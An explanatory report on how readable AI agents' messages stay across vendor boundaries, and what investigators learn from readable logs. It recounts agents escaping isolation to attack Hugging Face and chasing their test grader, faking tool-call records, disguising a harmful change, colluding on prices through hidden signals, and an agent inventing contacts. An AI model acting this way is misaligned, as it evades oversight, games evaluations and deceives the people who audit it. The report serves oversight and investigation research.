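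Agents in open environments also meet more unfamiliar agents than in any other setting, and an agent that writes to them in shorthand risks being misunderstood. This should slow the drift away from human language, though a shorthand can still spread if newcomers can learn it. If an unfamiliar model can learn a shorthand from a few public messages, an investigator could probably use a model to translate it. The translation would be a good guess, because there would be no published rule to check it against, and the messages would be neither readable nor decodable in the strict sense.

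Reid and colleagues advise companies to protect themselves by treating unknown agents as untrusted and dealing with them only over infrastructure whose safeguards the companies rely on. An airline that follows this advice has little reason to act on a message it can't interpret. If an agent works in a format people can't read, Reid and colleagues recommend requiring it to fill in a schema that includes a readable justification. They acknowledge that the justification may not match the agent's real reasoning.

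They leave open how much has to remain legible across the wider network. One possibility is to require every action and the reasoning behind it to be legible. Others are to build tools that interpret the agents' own formats, or to have agents produce separate records for people. The choice may be hard to make in time, because legibility can be lost gradually and without any visible failure. The seats would still get booked, and a company might discover the problem only when a passenger complained and nobody could read the log.

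## How much communication between AI systems crosses a vendor boundary?

When an airline distrusts unknown agents, the companies that make those agents have a reason to send requests the airline can check. That reason disappears when one company builds both systems. If the maker of a travel assistant wants its planning and booking agents to use something other than English, it can change both in one release without another company's agreement. The need to interoperate can therefore keep messages readable only when they pass between systems from different companies.

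The share of communication that crosses a vendor boundary depends on what one counts. Suppose a travel assistant's agents exchange 20 messages of 500 tokens each to work out which seat the traveller would like, then send one 20-token call to the airline. That call, the only message to cross the boundary, is 4.8 per cent of the messages and 0.2 per cent of the tokens, but it is also the only one that reserves a seat. An official who read only the messages at the boundary would find most of what she needs to know about what the agents do to other people, but very little about how they reached their decision.

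### Companies and model vendors

Several kinds of exchange look like communication between different vendors' AI systems, but not all of them are.

| Exchange | Different companies at the two ends? | A model at both ends? |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant asks the airline's agent for a seat | Yes | Yes |
| The assistant calls the airline's booking tool | Yes | Usually not |
| The assistant's planner hands work to its booker | No | Yes |
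| The assistant's software returns an encrypted record to its model's vendor | Yes | No |

Only the first is clearly the kind of exchange the argument describes, and even there the company that runs an agent may not have made its model. The assistant's maker might build its planning agent on one vendor's closed model and its booking agent on another's. Neither vendor exposes hidden states, so the two agents would have to exchange text even though one company owns both.

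The case where the assistant's maker and the airline rent their models from the same vendor is more worrying, because that vendor could carry encrypted messages or hidden states between them. If companies choose vendors independently, the chance that both ends of an exchange use the same one is the sum of the squares of the vendors' market shares. Hypothetical shares of 50, 30 and 20 per cent give 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 38 per cent, while shares of 80, 10 and 10 per cent give 66 per cent. Both companies would still have to agree to such a channel, but a concentrated market would remove one of the main technical obstacles to it.

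### A2A's supporters and its public agents

The number of organisations supporting A2A roughly tripled in the year to April 2026, to over 150, according to the Linux Foundation, but the project still gave the same figure in August. A2A Protocol says that ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use the protocol to connect workflows across their products. This would be traffic between vendors, but A2A Protocol doesn't give its volume.

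An independent count found few public Agent Cards. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and found 310 cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains. The true number of A2A agents is higher, because companies can also list cards in a private registry or give partners the address directly. Many more companies run agents than publish cards. In a 2026 survey the paper cites, 57 per cent of professionals said they already had agents in production.

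Other reports also suggest that A2A's use is limited so far. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 5 of 22 AI firms use it, though the sample is small. In TechTarget's *All agentic AI data access, orchestration hinges on these two standards*, a partner at the consultancy Emerton Data says that companies are still building agents for single tasks. Emerton itself uses MCP heavily but has made little use of A2A so far.

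Advertising may be an early exception, because its buyers and sellers are separate companies that trade constantly. Rijo describes buying agents that would read the cards of publishers' selling agents and open tasks with them. But the sample agents published by IAB Tech Lab, the industry's standards body, mainly use MCP and keep A2A for conversational queries.

Some A2A traffic never leaves the company that produces it. Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant out of several specialist agents and later had to move three of them into separate processes. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that Eon's engineers connected the three through A2A to avoid designing a separate interface for each. A standard designed to connect different vendors' agents can thus make a company's internal messages more readable too. But Eon controls every agent involved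 and could replace the format whenever it found a more efficient one.

### MCP mostly connects models to ordinary software

MCP is much more widely used. AI Central's *Protocols in Production* reports 97 million monthly downloads of MCP's Python and TypeScript toolkits by February 2026, and more than 10,000 published servers. Neither figure measures use. Automated build systems can download the same toolkit each time they run, and many published servers don't work. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 906 servers from lists on GitHub, 1,040 from the directory Smithery and 1,912 from ModelScope, but only 515 were left after it removed those that could not be deployed.

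Researchers can also look for running servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to collect candidates from search engines for internet-connected machines and send each one the message that opens an MCP session. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites an estimate of at least 21,000 MCP endpoints on the public internet in May 2026 and reports that its own tests confirmed about 640 of them as reachable and responsive. Of 464 servers confirmed in one round, 193 were unreachable about three days later. These counts leave out every server that runs on the user's own computer.

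Even an exact count of MCP calls would be a poor measure of communication between AI systems, because most tools are ordinary software. A call to the airline's booking tool has labelled fields partly because the tool's code has to find the row and the seat. The labels help an investigator, but they aren't evidence that two language models would keep their messages readable if neither needed them to be. The distinction between tools and AI systems may become less clear as companies put models behind their tools, which a client often can't detect.

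### One vendor's model directing copies of itself

Vendors are selling products in which agents mainly communicate with other copies of the same model. In OpenAI's Multi-agent service, a root agent creates subagents that run on its own model and can create subagents of their own. Three subagents can work at once by default, but the service sets no fixed limit on how many can work at once, how many can be created in total, or how many levels of subagents there can be. OpenAI's *Subagents* says that Codex, the company's coding tool, now enables subagent workflows by default.

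Vendors run many more agents for their own work. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that roughly 30,000 agents were running at once on one of its internal platforms. If each agent sent only one message an hour, they would send 720,000 a day. In the earlier invented example, a private channel between two companies broke even at about 685,000 messages a day. A company that controls both ends would break even sooner.

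OpenAI's service also shows what a boundary does to a message. Suppose the assistant's maker uses it and offers the subagents a tool for reserving seats. Its software might receive these two items, shown here in shortened form:

```
{"type":"agent_message","author":"/root","recipient":"/root/booker",
 "content":[{"type":"encrypted_content","encrypted_content":"enc_..."}]}

{"type":"function_call","name":"reserve_seat",
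 "arguments":"{\"flight\":150,\"row\":14,\"seat\":\"C\"}",
 "agent":{"agent_name":"/root/booker"}}
```

In the first, one agent sends instructions to another through OpenAI's servers. In the second, the subagent sends a request to the customer's software, which has to be able to read it. The same model, working on the same job, sends the customer's software a labelled message and sends its own copy a message that the software can't read. This fits the argument that readability depends on whether a message crosses the boundary, although here the recipient across the boundary is ordinary code, not another company's AI.

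OpenAI didn't need anyone's agreement to hide the internal messages, and it hid them for only some models. The Decoder reports that Codex encrypted them for two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, but still left them readable for Luna, the smallest version. For a time, developers also could not turn the encryption off for GPT-5.5, until OpenAI apparently switched that model back. Some handovers failed because the receiving agent could not decrypt its task, even when both agents ran on the same model.

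OpenAI's motive for the encryption is uncertain. Vaughan (2026), a blogger who writes about Codex, notes that OpenAI can still read the instructions but the developer cannot. Some developers suspect that OpenAI wants to stop competitors from training their models on the messages. The Decoder considers privacy just as plausible, since encryption lets a customer hold the intermediate data without OpenAI storing a plain copy. Neither motive involves making messages shorter or faster, so efficiency comparisons would not have predicted this change.

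### Records that only the vendor can open

Vendors also send encrypted data to themselves through their customers' systems, as OpenAI and Google do with records of a model's reasoning. With compaction, the encrypted data can also replace readable text. When a conversation passes a length the customer has set (200,000 tokens in one of OpenAI's examples), the service condenses it into an encrypted item. The customer can then drop everything before that item, which makes later requests smaller and quicker. The item can also include descriptions of tools the customer added during the conversation. With Multi-agent switched on, compaction happens automatically for the root agent and each subagent, even if the customer hasn't configured it.

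A company that keeps its own log has the original conversation, but it can't see which details the condensed version kept. Suppose the traveller asked early on for a seat away from the toilets and the condensed version left that out. The log would show her request, but not that the model no longer had it when choosing the seat.

The wrapper around these items is spreading from one vendor to another. xAI's *Advanced API Usage* describes an OpenAI-compatible compaction object containing an "opaque blob" that customers must return unmodified. Open Responses (2026), a published schema for requests to models, includes a compaction item that must have encrypted content, a string of up to 10,485,760 characters. Two vendors can follow such a schema without being able to open each other's items. This is a small, working example of a shared format whose contents outsiders can't read, though so far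 it only carries each vendor's data back to that vendor.

Encrypted records also make it harder to leave a vendor. If the assistant's maker switches from OpenAI to xAI halfway through a conversation, it can pay for the new model to read the original messages, if it kept them, but it can't transfer the old model's reasoning or condensed record. The loss hardly matters for one seat booking, but for an agent that has worked on a project for weeks, it could be a good reason to stay. Vendors have other reasons to encrypt the records, so this does not show that they do it to keep customers.

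### Can AI-written adapters undo lock-in?

In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) argue that language models will make it hard for companies to keep their services closed. (Marro also worked on Agora.) The two obstacles they see to connecting services are the cost of each link and large platforms' interest in keeping their users.

According to Marro and Torr, models weaken the first obstacle because they can read two companies' descriptions of their data, work out which fields correspond and write the code to convert between them. Software can then reuse that code without running the model again. The second obstacle weakens because an agent doesn't need the platform to grant access through a programming interface. It can open the website, read the page and fill in the form as a customer would. If the airline refused to deal with assistants, the traveller's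 assistant could select seat 14C on the public seat map. Marro and Torr state the general principle that a sufficiently advanced agent can replicate any computer interaction that a human can access.

Many platforms prohibit automated access in their terms of service, and the internet company Cloudflare sends suspected AI crawlers through a maze of decoy pages. Platforms have a fair complaint that agents use their servers without looking at the advertising or paying for the official interface. Marro and Torr accept this complaint and say agents should respect usage limits and fees.

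Lock-in could also move from platforms to agents. If most travellers used one assistant, its maker would have bargaining power over airlines and could favour those it had commercial deals with. The maker could also insist on its own channel, and an airline that depended on the assistant for bookings might accept whatever format the maker chose.

Marro and Torr's principle covers only what a human can access. An encrypted record of a model's reasoning isn't on any web page, and an AI-written adapter can't convert it without the key. Hidden states are almost as well protected, since an adapter for them needs access to the models' internals. As readable interfaces become easier to connect to, they become less useful for keeping customers, so a vendor that wants lock-in has more reason to put valuable information in channels people can't read.

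### Do adapters favour readable interfaces?

AI-written adapters work mostly from material made for people, such as web pages, field names and documentation, so a company that wants agents' business has a reason to explain itself in words. Marro and Torr recommend adding plain-text notes that spell out rules a human developer would already know, and attaching a short description to each button on a web page so an agent can call the matching function directly.

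But cheap adapters also reduce the need for a common format. Connecting ten systems takes 45 links if each pair is linked directly, or 10 if each system links to a shared standard. At an invented price of $20,000 per link, the standard saves $700,000. If a model can write each link for $20, the standard saves only $700, which is too little to fund work on a standard. Cheap adapters could therefore lead to many local formats, as with the converters that Farrell and Saloner studied.

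Most of those formats would probably still be readable. A model must work out what a format's fields mean before it can translate them, and it usually does so from names and documents that a person could read too. Outsiders would still have a harder time, because the documents might be private and each pair of companies could have its own format. Understanding the airline's messages with one assistant would then not help an outsider read its messages with another.

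Adapters can also introduce errors. Marro and Torr warn that a model may invent a correspondence between fields or leave out an important one, and the data may then be wrong without any visible failure. For example, an adapter that dropped the field for a wheelchair request would still produce a valid booking. If the messages on both sides of the adapter are readable, an investigator can compare them and find where the request disappeared. Marro and Torr suggest labelling each generated adapter with its version and a record of how it was made, which would help the investigator find the code responsible.

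Some people would rather require open interfaces by law. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to disclose specifications of its protocols, and the EU's Digital Markets Act now requires the largest messaging services to interoperate with smaller ones. Marro and Torr support such laws but think adapters can help sooner. These laws can increase the traffic between vendors without making it more readable. For instance, the EU's data protection regulation entitles people to their data in a "structured, commonly used, machine-readable" format, but a binary file could meet that standard.

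### What nobody has counted

Most messages between agents probably stay inside one company, since there are few public Agent Cards and products built on one vendor's model have spread. This is a guess, because nobody appears to have published a count of messages between different vendors' agents or an estimate of their share. Cloud companies that host A2A agents could partly answer the question by counting requests between different customers' agents. Model vendors could report how many messages between agents they encrypt.

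It would also help to know how often two companies' agents run on the same vendor's model, since that vendor could most easily replace the text the agents exchange with something else. A vendor that serves both agents could find this out from its own records. Outsiders usually can't, because A2A doesn't require a company to disclose which model its agent uses.

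## What can people learn from readable messages?

Readable messages help only if someone can read enough of them and understand them. An incident in July 2026 tested both conditions. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were meant to work in isolation, found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, describes what outsiders could learn from the record in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a contractor from the safety organisation Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI.

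All the agents belonged to one company, but the case still shows what a large readable record is worth to an investigator.

### Reading 70,000 messages

The agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. Each message had to fit into the name of a folder, so they wrote in clipped English joined by underscores:

```
zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA
```

The agent that wrote this had concluded that its assigned task was impossible and was looking for ideas. A person can read the words but would struggle to work that out. Other agents often seemed to understand such messages immediately, perhaps because they were copies of the same or similar models doing similar work. The investigators, however, first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a large project and learned only on their third visit that it referred to an agent.

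The agents' reasoning would take far longer to read than their messages. At ten seconds each, one person could read the roughly 63,000 messages that weren't files in 175 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and its reasoning in words, and these often ran to many millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only 2 million tokens, a person reading 300 tokens a minute would need about 70 working years to finish them.

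Because the messages were text, simple searches for character patterns could classify most of them. Excluding file fragments, just over half of the classified messages shared information or ideas, and about a quarter were questions or requests.

The investigators also used the messages to discover that their other records were incomplete. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285 transcripts. The investigators took a random sample of 100 messages, found that 15 concerned the attack, and could match only three of those to an agent whose transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 per cent of the activity, and provided a much fuller set. With that set, the investigators used AI tools to trace 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely author.

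The agents' goals became clear mainly from their transcripts. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, an AI classifier labeled 97 as wanting information about the program that graded their tests, though METR did not check these results in detail. One agent acknowledged in its private reasoning that the attack was outside its task, but continued because its peers were taking part. If the agents had belonged to several companies, an investigator at one company might have had all the messages but only her own company's transcripts.

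A readable record can still be false. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had faked at least one tool call, so that the record showed a different command or result from the real one. In one test, a command that should have printed "REAL" appeared to print "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious fakes but could not rule out subtler ones.

### Can AI systems do the reading?

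The investigators had agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided. METR says the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. A full investigation, including how training produced the behaviour, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

The AI summaries were often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked tool calls.

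Slanted summaries may be harder to catch than plain errors. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had disguised a harmful change as a routine one, and the summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. According to a second AI reviewer, the first reviewer might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. About 5 per cent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same model as the summarisers. The investigators saw no sign that the summarisers had lied, but weren't confident that they would have noticed a lie.

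A summariser built on another company's model might avoid some of these biases, but different models make similar mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which pairs of models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

METR believes a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. This belief rests on experience rather than a measured error rate, but it is a good reason to use summaries to find important messages and then read the originals. The investigators did so where they could, although their AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis.

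### Choosing what people read

A company supervising its agents while they work has less time than an investigator. Reid and colleagues warn that people who face too many approval requests start to trust the system and approve the requests by reflex. They recommend capping each reviewer's workload and sending people only the riskier decisions.

Suppose the airline's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and a person needs two minutes to review each one. Reviewing them all would take 333 hours a day, or more than 40 full-time staff. If only 2 per cent involve large sums or can't be reversed, one person can review those in less than seven hours.

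Ordinary code can easily do this sorting when fields are labelled, but fixed rules catch only the problems their writers foresaw. A request for the wrong seat is cheap, reversible and valid, so it would probably never reach a reviewer. Reid and colleagues also suggest slipping known errors into the reviewers' queue to measure how many they catch.

### A price without its reasons

Suppose the airline's purchasing agent asks a supplier's agent for 500 seat covers and receives this quote:

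```
{"quoteId":"Q-77","item":"seat cover","quantity":500,
 "unitPrice":42,"currency":"USD"}
```

The message shows the price but not how the supplier's agent reached it. The agent may have added a fixed margin to its costs, matched a competitor, or charged more because the airline's agent said the order was urgent. Under A2A's principle of opaque execution, the supplier doesn't have to explain the price, and few businesses want to reveal their costs to customers.

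The reasons for a price matter more if the price may break a rule. Reid and colleagues describe a marketplace that forbids price fixing. Each seller's agent has instructions to maximise profit and learns that competitors match its price cuts and often follow its price rises, so prices settle well above the competitive level. The agents never discuss prices, so an official could read every message between the sellers and find no agreement.

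Something similar may have happened with simpler software. Reid and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that in markets with two or three sellers, margins rose by roughly 36 per cent after the sellers adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms had no explicit way to communicate.

The marketplace could look for evidence in the agents' reasoning, where one may have written that undercutting doesn't pay. It could also monitor all the sellers' prices for matching rises. Readable quotes make that comparison easy, even though no single quote would look suspicious.

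### Joining two companies' logs

The airline and the supplier may each keep a detailed log of their own agent's work. Reid and colleagues say the chain of attribution breaks when nobody can join such records across the boundary between organisations. If both companies log the quote's identifier, an arbitrator with access to both logs might be able to reconstruct this sequence:

| Whose log | Entry |
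|---|---|
| Airline | Agent asks for 500 seat covers and says the order is urgent |
| Supplier | Agent calculates a standard price of $38 |
| Supplier | Agent adds $4 because the order is urgent |
| Both | Supplier's agent sends quote Q-77 for $42 |
| Airline | Agent accepts because its limit is $45 |

The airline's own log shows a sensible purchase at $3 below the limit. The supplier's log also shows that the airline paid $2,000 more because its agent mentioned the urgency. The airline could then tell its agent not to mention urgency in future.

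To make such a sequence trustworthy, Reid and colleagues propose that companies share a system for linking each agent to the organisation responsible for it. They also propose a shared log that nobody can alter unnoticed, in which each company signs the entries for its own agents. A signature commits the supplier to its agent's account, which makes the account harder to change later, but it can't prove that the agent really calculated $38. AP2's signed mandates already commit the signers to the terms of a purchase, but not to an account of the reasoning behind them.

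OpenAI's agents invented a signing scheme during the July incident, after one of them accidentally impersonated another. According to METR, at least 19 agents published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages. The signatures could show that two messages came from the same key holder, but there was no independent proof of who that was. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Companies would need both the shared identity system and software that always checks signatures.

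Joined logs can't always show which agent caused a problem. Reid and colleagues point out that even in a complete record, the decisive step may be hard to find or may not exist. In the marketplace with high prices, every agent responded reasonably to what it saw. Someone reading the logs could learn how the prices rose without finding any one agent that caused the rise.

### When a clear message misleads

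In the travel-booking example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot's accurate English request left out the departure airport and the class of travel, and the booking agent filled them in wrongly. An investigator can use the request to locate the mistake, even though nothing in it looks wrong. The ticket shows a departure airport that isn't in the request, so the booking agent must have supplied it. To learn why the agent chose that airport, the investigator would need the agent's own log.

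Both agents in that example belong to one company, and the problem is missing information. When agents from different companies communicate, they may also use the same word in different senses, and Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples. Suppose the order for seat covers includes this field:

```
{"deadline":"2026-12-01"}
```

The airline's agent means 1 December as the deadline for the covers to arrive, but the supplier's agent interprets it as the deadline for them to leave the warehouse. The message is readable and follows the schema. If the covers leave on 1 December and arrive a week later, each company's log will support its own side of the dispute.

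People usually prevent such misunderstandings by asking questions, confirming what they heard and correcting each other. Yuan and colleagues found that agent protocols have few built-in ways to do this. Reid and colleagues recommend that companies agree on the meaning of important terms, and that both agents acknowledge the terms before they commit to a deal. An acknowledgement such as "The covers will leave our warehouse on 1 December" would expose the ambiguity that merely repeating `deadline` would leave in place.

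Defining every word in advance would repeat the rigidity that held back KQML and FIPA-ACL. Companies could instead define only the terms that are expensive to misunderstand, such as those for delivery and payment, and use ordinary language for everything else.

A message can also be clear but untrue. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several AI companies share a workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When it asked another agent to look up the list, that agent created an empty file with a convincing name, and others treated the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them there were none. People could see the mistake because they could read what the agents wrote, but the agents didn't stop until a person intervened. Labelling each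 shared file with its author and evidence might have helped the agents too.

Agents could also hide a second meaning in an innocent-looking message. For instance, two sellers' agents might treat a price ending in 7 cents as a signal to raise prices. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which GPT-4o agents developed the kind of signalling such collusion would need. Rewording messages before delivery can remove many hidden signals, but wouldn't remove this one, because the price has to stay the same.

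### A record that outlives the model

If OpenAI's agents had exchanged hidden states in July, METR's investigators couldn't have searched the messages by topic, picked out the 15 about the attack, or checked a summary of the messages against the originals. They could still have counted the messages and read the agents' reasoning.

If the agents had exchanged hidden states instead of English, investigators might have had no way to interpret the messages. Tools for interpreting hidden states generally need the model that produced them, and about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted. METR had no access to the model, and OpenAI said its own researchers didn't either, but the English messages could still be read without it.

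The same problem could come up in ordinary business disputes. The airline and the supplier might end up in court years after their agents agreed on the seat covers, when both companies have replaced their models. A judge could still read the quote for $42 without the old models.
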